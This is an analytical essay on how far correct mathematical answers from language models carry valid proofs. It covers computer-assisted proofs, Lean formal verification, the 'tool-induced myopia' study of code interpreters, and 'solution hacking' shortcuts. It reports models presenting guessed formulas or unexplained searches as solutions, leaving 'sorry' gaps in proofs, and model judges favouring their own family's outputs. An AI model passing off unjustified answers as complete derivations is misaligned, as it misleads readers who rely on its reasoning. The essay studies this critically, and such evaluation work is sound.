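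Mathematicians accept some proofs that no person could complete by hand. Schwartz dates the use of exhaustive search with a proof of completeness in pure mathematics to the four-colour theorem of 1976. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions that share a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the infinitely many possible maps to a finite list of configurations, then used a computer to check each one. The six-integer problem has the same structure on a tiny scale, because the inequality that limits n to 6 leaves only finitely many cases to check.

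In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey the proof, meaning read it through and check every step. He argued that accepting the theorem meant accepting something like the result of an experiment, which would change what mathematicians meant by a proof. Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered that mathematicians had long relied on calculations whose correctness they took partly on trust.

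The dispute over the four-colour theorem is about whether to trust the computer. The complaint about Gemini's script is that the solution gives no reason why the values the script tested were enough. That objection would stand even if everyone trusted the output. Appel and Haken did explain why their list of cases was enough, so the four-colour theorem is a poor defence of a script whose choice of values is unexplained.

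A program with a bug can skip cases and still report that it has finished. Schwartz recommends checking the program's list of results against an identity that only the complete list can satisfy. In his example about lattices (regular grids of points), Siegel's mass formula gives in advance what the weights of all the lattices must add up to. If the weights of the lattices found match that total, the list is complete.

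The six-integer problem allows a similar check on the list of ways to pair the numbers. The smallest number can have any of five partners, and the smallest of those left can have any of three, so the list should contain 5 × 3 = 15 pairings. The check is reliable only if this expected count is right. The solution printed by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues gives the total as 15, but the formula beside it has the wrong divisor and would give 45.

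Another of Schwartz's precautions is to plant a known solution and see whether the program finds it. Gemini did something similar by accident, since its algebra had already produced n = 6 before the script found it. This was some evidence that the code worked, but not evidence about values of n beyond the bound.

Some computations also produce a result that is much easier to check than to find. Schwartz's toolkit was used on the Watson integral, which describes random walks on a three-dimensional grid. Mathematicians had wondered since 1939 whether the integral can be written as a product of two standard functions called elliptic integrals when the walker moves at different rates along the three axes. Any such product satisfies a differential equation of order 4. The software found an equation of order 5 for the integral and proved that none of lower order exists in general, which rules the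 formula out. The identity behind the order-5 equation was hard to find, but anyone can confirm it by differentiation, without trusting the model that ran the search.

In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, so the code is itself the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, another proof assistant, which largely answered the practical worry about errors in the original programs.

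One theorem that Sun and colleagues wrote in Lean states that if a prime p divides 2ⁿ + 1, then p does not leave remainder 7 when divided by 8. A Python loop could test this for millions of values of p and n, but Lean would not accept those tests as a proof, because the theorem is about all p and all n, so a proof has to cover them all. For the problem about six consecutive integers, a Lean proof would likewise need the inequality that limits n to 6, or something equivalent, and could then check the remaining cases by computation. Sun and colleagues point out that an unjustified guess or assumption of symmetry fails to compile.

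Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", which software can detect. Kimina Prover, one of the models that Sun and colleagues tested, used it in 8 per cent of its responses, and they counted those proofs as incomplete. An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a test of formal proofs in graduate-level mathematics, rejected any attempt that added one.

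The kernel cannot check whether the formal theorem means the same as the original problem. If someone leaves out a condition or mistranslates a definition, Lean may certify a proof of the wrong statement. Ravi and colleagues had at least one other person review each formal statement. Sun and colleagues relied mostly on language models for this review and brought in human experts for statements that contained axioms. This costs less than human review, but several runs of one model may well miss the same mistake.

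Formal proofs were also much harder for models to produce than final answers. Ravi and colleagues gave 13 models up to 40 turns on each of 200 problems, with tools to search Lean's library and run Lean code. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 33.5 per cent of the theorems, and Gemini 3 Pro came second with 18.5 per cent. These models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. Models that ran more code tended to prove more theorems, although the correlation was modest and GPT-5 did fairly well with very few runs. Each run showed the model which steps Lean had rejected or which goals remained unproved, whereas a Python search that ends by printing 43 gives no such feedback.

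## What happens to the written reasoning when a code tool is added

Gemini's solution about six consecutive integers lacked a bound on n, and o4-mini's solution about the lame king lacked a proof that no path is longer. Both models had a code interpreter, but it may not have caused the gaps, since models also skip steps when they work entirely in prose. A fair test would give the same model the same problems with and without the tool and compare its written solutions.

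Fatahi Bayat and colleagues ran such a test on seven models in 2025 and published it in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. When the models had a code tool, their accuracy rose on average and their written reasoning became slightly worse on most measures. The effect is smaller and less uniform than the paper's headline figures suggest, and the study cannot fully separate the effect of code from the effect of harder problems.

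### The definition and the problems

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues classify tool-induced myopia, the narrowing of a model's reasoning to what the code tool can compute, as a hallucination. The word "hallucination" usually refers to invented facts, but in tool-induced myopia every statement can be true and every program can run correctly. The fault is using a computation in place of a necessary derivation, so the label does not apply to code that only supplements a derivation.

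The definition applies only if the tool caused the model to leave out the derivation. A reader can't establish that from one transcript, because it doesn't show what the model would have written without the tool.

To provoke the fault, the researchers wanted problems where Python helps but is not enough. A missing derivation might not matter if a program could solve the whole problem, and the model would have no reason to run code if it were useless. They asked GPT-5 whether Python would help with each of 3,472 competition problems, and whether it would be enough without further reasoning. They kept the 1,679 problems for which GPT-5 said Python would help but not be enough, named the collection PYMATH, and set aside 1,000 for evaluation. About 900 of those come from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and only three come from the AIME.

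Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that this filter is imperfect and think its mistakes hide part of the effect. The mistakes could also exaggerate the effect, because a judge may mark a solution down for omitting steps that a complete search made unnecessary.

### Four ways to measure a solution

The seven models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic. Each answered the problems once with a code interpreter and once without. When the interpreter was available, using it was optional.

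Final-answer accuracy shows whether the tool helped a model reach the right answer. The other three measures cover only solutions with correct answers, because they are meant to assess how the model reached those answers.

The *win rate* comes from direct comparisons. GPT-5 compares a model's two solutions to a problem and scores the severity of each solution's errors from 0 to 5 in logic, assumptions, "creativity" (the choice of strategy) and algebra or arithmetic. The solution with the lower average score wins, or the one with clearer reasoning if the averages are equal. A win rate of 50 per cent means no overall preference.

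All four kinds of error count equally, so better arithmetic can make up for a missing argument. Suppose the solution without code has an arithmetic error of severity 3 and no other fault, which gives an average of 0.75. The solution with code has perfect arithmetic but an unjustified leap of severity 2, which gives 0.5, so it wins. The win rate also counts a narrow win as much as an overwhelming one.

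For the *miss rate*, GPT-5 splits a reference solution into its smallest self-contained steps and looks for each one in the model's solution:

miss rate = missing reference steps / all reference steps.

If the reference has eight steps and the model's solution contains five of them, the miss rate is 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. The miss rate can mislead because a problem can have several valid solutions. A solver can settle the six-integer problem by using an inequality and checking 90 cases, or by solving 45 quadratic equations. If the reference uses the inequality, a complete solution by equations will have a high miss rate. The researchers acknowledge this weakness.

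The last measure comes from a *process reward model*, a model trained to score each step of a solution. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues combined the step scores into one score per solution. They used a model that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had trained in *ProcessBench* on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labelled steps. The model can only assess steps that are present, so it may overlook a missing one.

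Such models also misjudge the steps they are given. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes how they often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, partly because correct steps outnumber incorrect ones in the training data. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that the two models it tested correctly ignored changes of style but often failed to penalise reasoning whose meaning had been corrupted.

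### Accuracy rose, and the reasoning scores mostly fell

All figures in the table are percentages. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the solution from the model with the tool won.

| Model | Accuracy, no tool | Accuracy, tool | Miss rate, no tool | Miss rate, tool | Win rate, tool | Reward-model score, no tool | Reward-model score, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 45.7 | 49.9 | 41.4 | 93.0 | 88.9 |
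| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 48.1 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 88.6 | 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 45.5 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 73.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 57.5 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 47.3 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 40.9 | 45.4 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 50.9 | 52.8 | 58.6 | 77.9 | 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 46.2 | 48.8 | 47.6 | 76.7 | 71.1 |

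(The paper prints 37.6 and 45.9 for the average accuracy and miss rate without the tool, which do not quite match its own rows.)

The most consistent result was a rise in the miss rate, which occurred in every model. But the average rise was 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a step in a ten-step reference solution. Correct solutions lacked 46 per cent of the reference steps even without the tool, so code does not explain most of the missing steps.

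Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give a much more dramatic figure in the abstract, where they write that models without tools win "up to 41.5% more often" in comparisons of reasoning. The figure comes from GPT-4.1-mini, the most extreme case in favour of solutions without tools. Its solutions without the tool won 58.6 per cent of comparisons and its solutions with the tool won 41.4 per cent, a ratio of 1.415 but a gap of 17.2 percentage points. In *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs*, a summary from the company where the researchers work, Megagon Labs writes that models without tools outperform the others "by up to 41.5%", which is easy to misread as a difference in points or in quality.

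Averaged over the seven models, solutions without the tool won 52.4 per cent of comparisons and solutions with it won 47.6 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second, as the abstract does, shows that solutions without the tool won about 10 per cent more often. The largest ratio in the table, however, favours the solutions with the tool: Claude Opus 4's won 58.6 per cent of comparisons against 41.3 per cent for those without it, a ratio of 1.42.

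The judge preferred the solutions written with the tool over those written without it for only two models, Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini, and for o4-mini the preference was tiny. These two models also gained the most accuracy from code, 12.5 and 19.3 points. If gaining accuracy this way made the reasoning worse, we would expect the models that gained the most to lose the comparisons most clearly, and they did not.

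Some of these preferences could be chance. If the judge compared only pairs in which both answers were correct, as the method implies, there were at most 287 pairs for GPT-4.1-mini and 246 for GPT-4.1. With so few pairs, a win rate can easily be four or five percentage points from 50% even if the judge has no preference. On a rough calculation, the judge clearly preferred solutions without the tool for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, and solutions with it for Claude Opus 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline, and the other three results are compatible with no preference.

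GPT-4.1-mini is also an odd model to base the headline result on because it lost accuracy when it had the tool and ran code on only 16.4 per cent of problems. If its solutions had lost every comparison in which it ran code and won half of the rest, its win rate would have been 41.8 per cent, slightly above the actual 41.4. Unless it ran code much more often on the problems the judge compared, the tool must have affected solutions in which no code ran. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that merely offering a Python tool lowered a model's accuracy.

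The reward-model scores are even harder to interpret. They are highest for GPT-4.1-mini, one of the weakest models in the study, and lowest for GPT-5, the strongest. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues cite earlier findings that these reward models perform poorly on long solutions in which a model corrects itself. That could also explain part of the 20-point fall for Claude Opus 4, if solutions with code contain more false starts. The judge preferred the solutions that the reward model penalized most.

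Fatahi Bayat and colleagues say a model shows tool-induced myopia when its accuracy holds steady or improves while its win rate falls, its miss rate rises and its reward-model score drops. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash show the complete pattern, along with GPT-4.1-mini if a 1.3-point loss in accuracy counts as steady.

### Fewer slips in calculation, more unsupported claims

The study's best evidence for the hypothesis comes from the kinds of error in the solutions. GPT-5 checked for each of the four kinds in solutions to problems that a model had answered correctly both with and without the tool, so the comparison used the same problems. With the tool, errors in logic were more common in all seven models, by 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points, and unsupported or incorrect assumptions were more common in six of the seven, by up to 5.8 points.

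Errors in algebra and arithmetic fell by 2.4 points on average, as expected when Python does the calculations, but they fell in only four models and rose slightly in the other three. Errors of strategy increased in four models and decreased in three, although Fatahi Bayat and colleagues write that they increased in almost all cases. The shift towards faults in logic and assumptions is therefore much better supported than the other changes.

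These figures also help to explain the result for Claude Opus 4. With the tool, its unsupported assumptions rose by 5.8 points and its logic errors by 1.9, but its strategy errors fell by 9.0 and its algebra errors by 10.3. The win rate weights all four equally, so the judge could prefer these solutions even though more of them contained an unjustified claim. Someone who wants a proof would weigh the errors differently, because a calculation error is usually easier to fix than a missing argument.

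### How often the models used code

Thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, used code on more problems than non-thinking models did, by about 50 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4 used it on 99.8 per cent of problems and GPT-5 on 73.7 per cent, compared with 25.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 14.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that thinking models run a higher risk of tool-induced myopia, but the model that used code most also had the best win rate.

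To test whether more code meant worse reasoning, the researchers grouped solutions by the number of calls to the code interpreter: 0–3, 4–7, 8–11, and 12 or more. As the number of calls rose, solutions written without the tool won more often in most models. Miss rates generally increased, and reward-model scores typically fell. Some of these trends reversed in the group with 12 or more calls, which contained few solutions.

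The grouping combines solutions that ran no code with those that made up to three calls. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no code on roughly three-quarters or more of the problems, so most of their solutions must be in that group. The trend therefore compares light use with heavy use and gives little information about the difference between some code and none.

The number of calls also does not show what the code was for. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a thinking model from the Qwen family used Python mainly to check conclusions it had already reached by reasoning. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) describes a failure opposite to myopia, "Tool Ignored", in which the code returns a correct result but the model keeps its own wrong reasoning. In the formal proofs that Ravi and colleagues studied, models that ran more code tended to do better, although Grok 4.1 Fast ran a lot of code but proved few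 theorems.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also tested whether complicated code explained the miss rate. They measured the average number of lines per code block and the code's cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. Neither had a statistically significant correlation with the miss rate in any model. This makes sense, because a four-line loop can replace a proof as easily as a long program can. But the test could have missed a moderate relationship. The correlations for cyclomatic complexity reached 0.26, which would have been significant with about 60 or more solutions, so the sample for that result must have been smaller.

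### What people found in the worst cases

An automatic score cannot show that a particular solution has tool-induced myopia, so the researchers also read some solutions. From the correct solutions that had lost to the version without the tool and contained steps that the reward model had flagged, they chose the ten with the highest miss rates for each model. They found tool-induced myopia in 38 of these 70 solutions (54.3 per cent).

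The researchers picked these solutions because three measures suggested that something was wrong, so the result does not show how common the fault is. A random sample would probably contain far fewer cases. Of the 70 most suspicious solutions, 32 did not have the fault. The result also cannot establish the paper's claim that the scores track the fault, because the researchers had no comparison group of solutions with good scores.

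While reading, the annotators collected phrases that came just before the model replaced an argument with a computation. They grouped them into four types:

| Type of phrase | Examples | Distinct wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical checking | "one checks numerically", "let's verify numerically" | 17 |
| Verification with code | "let's double-check with code", "use Python to analyze" | 13 |
| Approximation or convergence | "results seem to be converging", "verify this pattern" | 12 |
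| Systematic search | "let's check more values systematically", "exhaustive check up to x" | 4 |

Readers can use these phrases to decide where to look, but the phrases are weak evidence on their own. "Let's double-check with code" could just as well introduce a sensible check of a finished derivation. The annotators took the phrases only from solutions in which they had found the fault, so nobody knows how often sound solutions contain the same words. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues therefore treat them as indicators rather than proof.

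The telltale phrases were most obvious in weaker models. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, tended to replace a derivation with a computed result without saying so. Searching for these phrases would therefore be least effective on GPT-5.

### Did the code cause the change?

Comparing each model with itself is a good start, because a generally weak model is weak with or without the tool. The researchers also limited their analysis of error types to problems that the model got right both times. One of two remedies they tried gives some further evidence that the tool affects the written reasoning. GPT-4.1 with the tool had lost to the version without it more often than it won, but it won more often than it lost after a one-sentence instruction to treat code only as a source of hints. So the quality of the written solution depends partly on how a model uses the tool, not just on whether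 it has one.

Problem difficulty is the most obvious alternative explanation for the trend with more frequent calls. A model that is stuck will probably run more code, and its solution may be worse because the problem is hard. Zheng and colleagues had experts look for the earliest error in solutions that open models wrote without tools. They counted missing justifications as errors. Among solutions with correct answers, 3.5 per cent had a faulty step on grade-school problems, 18.8 per cent on the harder MATH collection, 32.2 per cent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 per cent on Omni-MATH. These models were from 2024, but the increase shows that difficulty alone can produce the kind of decline that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues associate with frequent calls.

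Comparing two solutions to the same problem removes some of this confusion, but a pair counts only if the model also got the answer right without code. On a hard problem, a correct answer without code will often come from a good derivation. The comparison also leaves out the problems that the model could solve only by computing, including at least 193 for o4-mini, so it doesn't measure the reasoning in the solutions that code made possible.

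The miss rate has the reverse problem, because its rise from 45.5 to 47.6 per cent with the tool could come entirely from a change in which problems are counted. Megagon Labs' *TIM*, the public release of the problems and evaluation code, calculates the rate from one file of correct solutions at a time. With the tool, o4-mini got 644 answers right instead of 451, and the additional problems were presumably harder. If the miss rate on the original 451 stayed the same, a rate of about 52.5 per cent on the other 193 would produce the whole rise. Omni-MATH has difficulty ratings, so a reanalysis could compare problems of similar difficulty.

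Giving a model a tool also changes its instructions and the format it has to work in. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) separated these changes from the benefit of computation. They tested three models on grade-school word problems with related but useless text added. GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.7 per cent with ordinary written reasoning and 86.8 per cent when it had to use the format for tool calls but had no tool. With a dummy tool that returned nothing useful, its score fell to 48.8 per cent. With a working calculator it scored 76.6 per cent, still well below its score with ordinary written reasoning.

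In this experiment, the calculator's results raised accuracy, but the procedure for using it lowered accuracy by more. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the quality of written reasoning, and their problems were much easier than those in PYMATH. Some of the drop with the dummy tool may also have come from the confusion of calling a calculator that doesn't work. Still, the result suggests that GPT-4.1-mini's win rate may have been poor because the tool format made its written solutions worse, even on problems where it ran no code. PYMATH has no dummy-tool condition that could test this.

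### What the judge could see

GPT-5 selected the problems, checked the answers, chose the winners, counted the missing steps and classified the errors. Four of the seven models came from the same company, and one was GPT-5 itself. Model judges often favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each of eight models ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also tended to give higher scores to other models from their own family. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found no overall favouritism when a newer judge, GPT-5.4, assessed its own use of tools, although it overrated itself on one measure.

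This bias toward OpenAI's models cannot easily skew the win rate, because both solutions in a pair come from the same model. It could distort comparisons between models, such as the finding that GPT-5 has the lowest miss rate without the tool. A judge might also prefer continuous prose to a solution interrupted by programs, which would count against the tool in every pair. To rule that out, mathematicians would have to grade a random sample of pairs. The 70 solutions that the researchers read were neither randomly chosen nor paired.

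The judge also worked from the solutions the models returned. Thinking models do much of their reasoning before writing the solution, and their developers generally show users only a summary of it or nothing at all. A derivation missing from GPT-5's solution may have been part of that hidden reasoning. A reader still couldn't check it, but this possibility weakens the claim that the tool stops a model from using its internal reasoning abilities. The study measures the validity and completeness of the visible text, which can get worse even if the reasoning behind it doesn't.

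Some of the reasoning may also be in the code. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes a model trained to reason almost entirely through programs, with no prose between them. On one problem from the 2026 AIME, the model used prose only to rewrite a + b + ab as (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, then did the rest with a series of programs, some of which checked the others. Such a solution would probably have a high miss rate against a reference written in prose. It could still be a complete argument if the programs cover every case and a reader can see why they do.

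### Evidence from newer models

The models in the PYMATH study all date from 2025. Megagon Labs has released the evaluation problems and the judging code, but nobody seems to have published the same comparison for 2026 models. The newer studies mostly measure how much code helps models reach an answer.

A code tool still helps a great deal on some tasks. *MathConstraint* (2026) tests models on automatically generated combinatorial problems, where they must find an arrangement that satisfies a list of conditions or determine that none exists. Python raised accuracy from 66.9 to 80.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, from 51.7 to 72.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 18.5 to 70.5 per cent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Without Python, Claude tended to settle on invalid arrangements after relatively little reasoning, and the code supplied the computation it had skipped. *MathConstraint* concludes that tools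 and written reasoning can partly replace each other, which is close to the mechanism that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues propose. But it grades only the results, so it cannot show whether the explanations became worse.

*TIDE-Bench* (2026) found that on mathematical tasks, tool calls could shorten the reasoning without necessarily improving the answer. Shorter reasoning may mean the model left out an argument, or only that it no longer had to write out long calculations, and a word count does not show which.

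In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of 100 questions based largely on recent mathematical research, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 without code and 90 with it. The run with code also let the model reason for longer, so code may not explain the whole improvement. Without code, the model often used up its token limit on repeated web searches, and it gave no answer to 16 questions.

*The Endless Exam* (2026) asks for mathematical objects and scores them by how good they are. GPT-6 Astra produced a valid object for all 69 tasks even without tools. Code and web access raised its overall score from 91.9 to 143.2. A missing derivation does not lower the score on this kind of task, because the examiner can check the object directly and the model need not prove that no better one exists.

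## Correct answers without derivations when no code is run

Code does not account for most of the missing steps in Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' comparison. Solutions written entirely in text give some idea of the other causes.

### Olympiad answers in 2025

A model does not need a program to guess. Suppose a problem asks for every function f on the real numbers that satisfies

f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y)

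for all x and y. If f(x) = kx for some constant k, both sides equal k(x² − y²), so these functions work. They also happen to be the only ones, so a solver who tries kx and stops there has the correct answer. Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, use this example to illustrate how language models often handle olympiad problems.

The trial doesn't show why no other function works. Setting y = 0 gives f(x²) = x f(x), and setting x = 0 gives f(−y²) = −y f(y), which is −f(y²). The equation then becomes f(x² − y²) = f(x²) − f(y²), so f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all a and b. The rule for squares now gives f((x + 1)²) = (x + 1)(f(x) + f(1)), while expanding the square first gives x f(x) + 2f(x) + f(1). These are equal only if f(x) = x f(1), so f must have the form kx. Code would have been little use here, because no search can check every function on the real numbers.

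Mahdavi and colleagues had seven evaluators grade five models' solutions to 455 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists. Each evaluator was a former national-level olympiad medallist, or a PhD holder or PhD student in a relevant field. The description of the procedure doesn't mention a code tool. DeepSeek R1 did best, with fully correct solutions to 3.8 per cent of the problems.

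The models looked much better on the problems that ask for a definite answer. DeepSeek R1 gave the right answer to 63.2 per cent of them, but none of those solutions was fully correct. OpenAI's o3-mini got 48.3 per cent of the answers right, and 14.3 per cent of its correct answers came with a correct solution. For o1, the figures were 30.8 and 12.5 per cent. The table gives no counts, but the 14.3 and 12.5 per cent could come from very few solutions, such as two in fourteen and one in eight. The standard was also strict, since a solution with some of the essential steps counted only as "partially correct".

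The evaluators found that invented theorems and facts were the most common fault in four of the five models. Two of their other fault categories, generalising from a few examples and finding an answer by trial and error, are closer to what a model does when it uses a Python loop.

Inequalities make it easy to separate an answer from its justification. Suppose we want the largest C for which a² + b² ≥ Cab holds for all positive a and b. Setting a = b shows that C is at most 2. Guessing that C = 2 gives the right answer, but proving it requires the fact that (a − b)² is never negative. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that on IneqMath, a test of inequality problems published by Sheng and colleagues in 2025, the accuracy of top models drops substantially when every step has to be sound.

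### Stronger models, asked for proofs

All of these models are now old. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded university-level proofs by five later models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. In areas such as analysis, the average score was often around 0.88 out of 1, but fewer proofs than this suggests reached the 0.9 needed to pass. Many proofs were well organised and plausible but had a few subtle gaps that invalidated the argument. The models were good at recalling standard theorems but poor at searching a finite set of possibilities for a construction, which a program could have done for them.

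A few months later, *Beyond Benchmarks* reported a score of 98 per cent for GPT-5.5 on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, a set of six proof problems. A panel of models graded the solutions, and people then reviewed them all. GPT-5.5 also scored 74 per cent on questions from recent research papers, for which MathArena gives models no tools. But models still often claimed to prove false statements that MathArena gave them, and any such proof must contain an error.

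In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) asked language models for rigorous solutions to 382 competition problems with definite answers. A solution passed only if its final answer was correct and its argument complete. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 93.4 per cent of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60.7 per cent and the small Qwen3-8B on 8.1 per cent. At most 6.6 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers therefore lacked a complete argument, and the share was that high only if it got every answer right. The other two scores set no useful limit on this share, because those models may have got more answers wrong.

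A model judge decided whether each argument was complete, and it may have accepted some that were not. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* tested judges on solutions that had a correct answer but invalid reasoning. Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6 per cent of them, GPT-5 to 48.4 per cent and o1 to 74.8 per cent. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used GPT-5 as their judge. Petrov and colleagues did check their judge against GPT-5.4 on 200 solutions, resolving disagreements by hand, and found that their judge was 93.5 per cent accurate.

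The gap between answers and proofs also seems to be smaller for better models. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a simple logical language that a program can check. GPT-4.1 scored 35 per cent on one of the easier proof tasks and 87.6 per cent on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems graded only on final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94 and 91 per cent respectively. The comparison is loose because the two tests use different problems and most models now score close to the maximum on MATH 500.

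Most of these tests explicitly required a proof. A model may write something quite different when it only has to solve the problem. Petrov and colleagues found that even an instruction to be very brief lowered the share of passing solutions by a median of 10.9 points, as models skipped important steps or asserted them without proof.

### What counts as solution hacking

Ren and colleagues studied solutions that models wrote without any special demand for rigour. They use the term *solution hacking* for a correct answer that a model reaches by a shortcut in place of the ability the problem is meant to test. For a problem q, they write C(q) for that ability and M(q) for the methods that experts would accept as ways of using it. M(q) can contain several methods, so a solution is not a hack just because it differs from the reference. They apply the definition by asking three questions:

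- Does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem is meant to test?
- Does it bypass the tested ability, rather than use it in a legitimate way?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer independently, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

The same technique can therefore be legitimate in one solution and a hack in another. Trying possible roots of an equation is legitimate if the method is accepted and the solver tries every candidate. Remembering a likely answer and checking it against one condition is a hack if other candidates could also meet that condition.

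Ren and colleagues sorted the hacks into five strategies and a sixth group for the rest. The shares below are for the 405 hacks their judge found in mathematics.

| Strategy | What the model does | Share of hacks (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula guessing | Assumes a formula and checks or adjusts it instead of deriving it | 44.0 |
| Answer guessing | Proposes a likely answer and checks that it fits | 24.7 |
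| Numerical search | Closes in on a value by repeated calculation | 9.1 |
| Pattern guessing | Generalises from a few cases | 8.4 |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates, perhaps stopping at the first that fits | 7.2 |
| Other | Asserts a decisive result, or solves an easier problem | 6.7 |

One model had to find the greatest length of a closed tour through 1038 equally spaced points on a circle. It stated a "known" formula, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and then substituted 1038. It gave no argument that a longer tour was impossible.

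Another model guessed a formula for the nth term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and has 16 as its tenth term. Its formula was the whole-number part of nφ, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. That fits these terms, but so does the whole-number part of 1.6n. The two formulas agree until the thirteenth term, which is 21 using φ and 20 using 1.6.

About a quarter of the mathematics hacks use numerical search, pattern guessing or enumeration, the strategies that an interpreter makes much easier. More than two-thirds use guessed formulas or answers. These shares are rough, because the experts and an early version of the judge chose the same strategy for only 47.8 per cent of the 67 solutions that both considered hacks. If the shares are roughly right, most of the shortcuts rely on guessing or recall rather than search.

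### Six primes and a complete justification

The main example in the paper fits the definition less well than Ren and colleagues claim. The problem gives a 32-digit number N and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model took the sixth root of N, about 200,162.3, and concluded that the primes must be close to it. It tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality, then multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until a product equaled N.

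A smaller version shows why this works. Three consecutive primes with product 7429 can't all be smaller than its cube root, about 19.5, or all larger, so they must lie on both sides of it. Trying primes near 19.5 gives 17 × 19 × 23 = 7429. No other primes have this product, because every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order.

Ren and colleagues object that the model verified only that its candidate matches the given product, but the same theorem makes that check sufficient for the original problem. If the primality tests and the multiplication are right, the match proves that the six primes work and that no others do. The solution therefore passes the third test. The only remaining objection is that the search bypassed the number theory the problem was meant to test.

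An examiner may care whether a solution uses the intended method, but a reader who wants to know whether the answer is right has no reason to. A student can also use the intended method and still leave out a necessary case. Ren and colleagues' rates combine unintended methods with incomplete justifications, because their judge can flag a solution for bypassing the intended method even when its justification is complete. The tour and the sequence are much better examples of an answer without a justification.

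### How often models take shortcuts

The main experiment covers 3,528 solutions by eleven models to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems come from competition-level collections and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. The prompt asked the models to solve each problem step by step and show their full reasoning. It did not mention tools, so the models probably worked without code, but Ren and colleagues do not state that tools were off.

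All figures in the table are percentages. The hack rate is the share of solutions that the judge flagged.

| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Hack rate, all solutions | Hack rate, correct answers | Correct and not hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 22.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 37.5 |
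| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 14.1 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 38.2 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 35.7 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 50.3 | 28.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but drops to third, behind Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, if hacked answers get no credit. Ren and colleagues write that the hack rate among correct answers grows steeply as models get weaker. The two weakest models fit this pattern, although GPT-4.1's rate is based on only about 30 correct answers. Among the other nine, the rate ranges from 8.2 to 23.9 per cent and has no obvious connection with accuracy.

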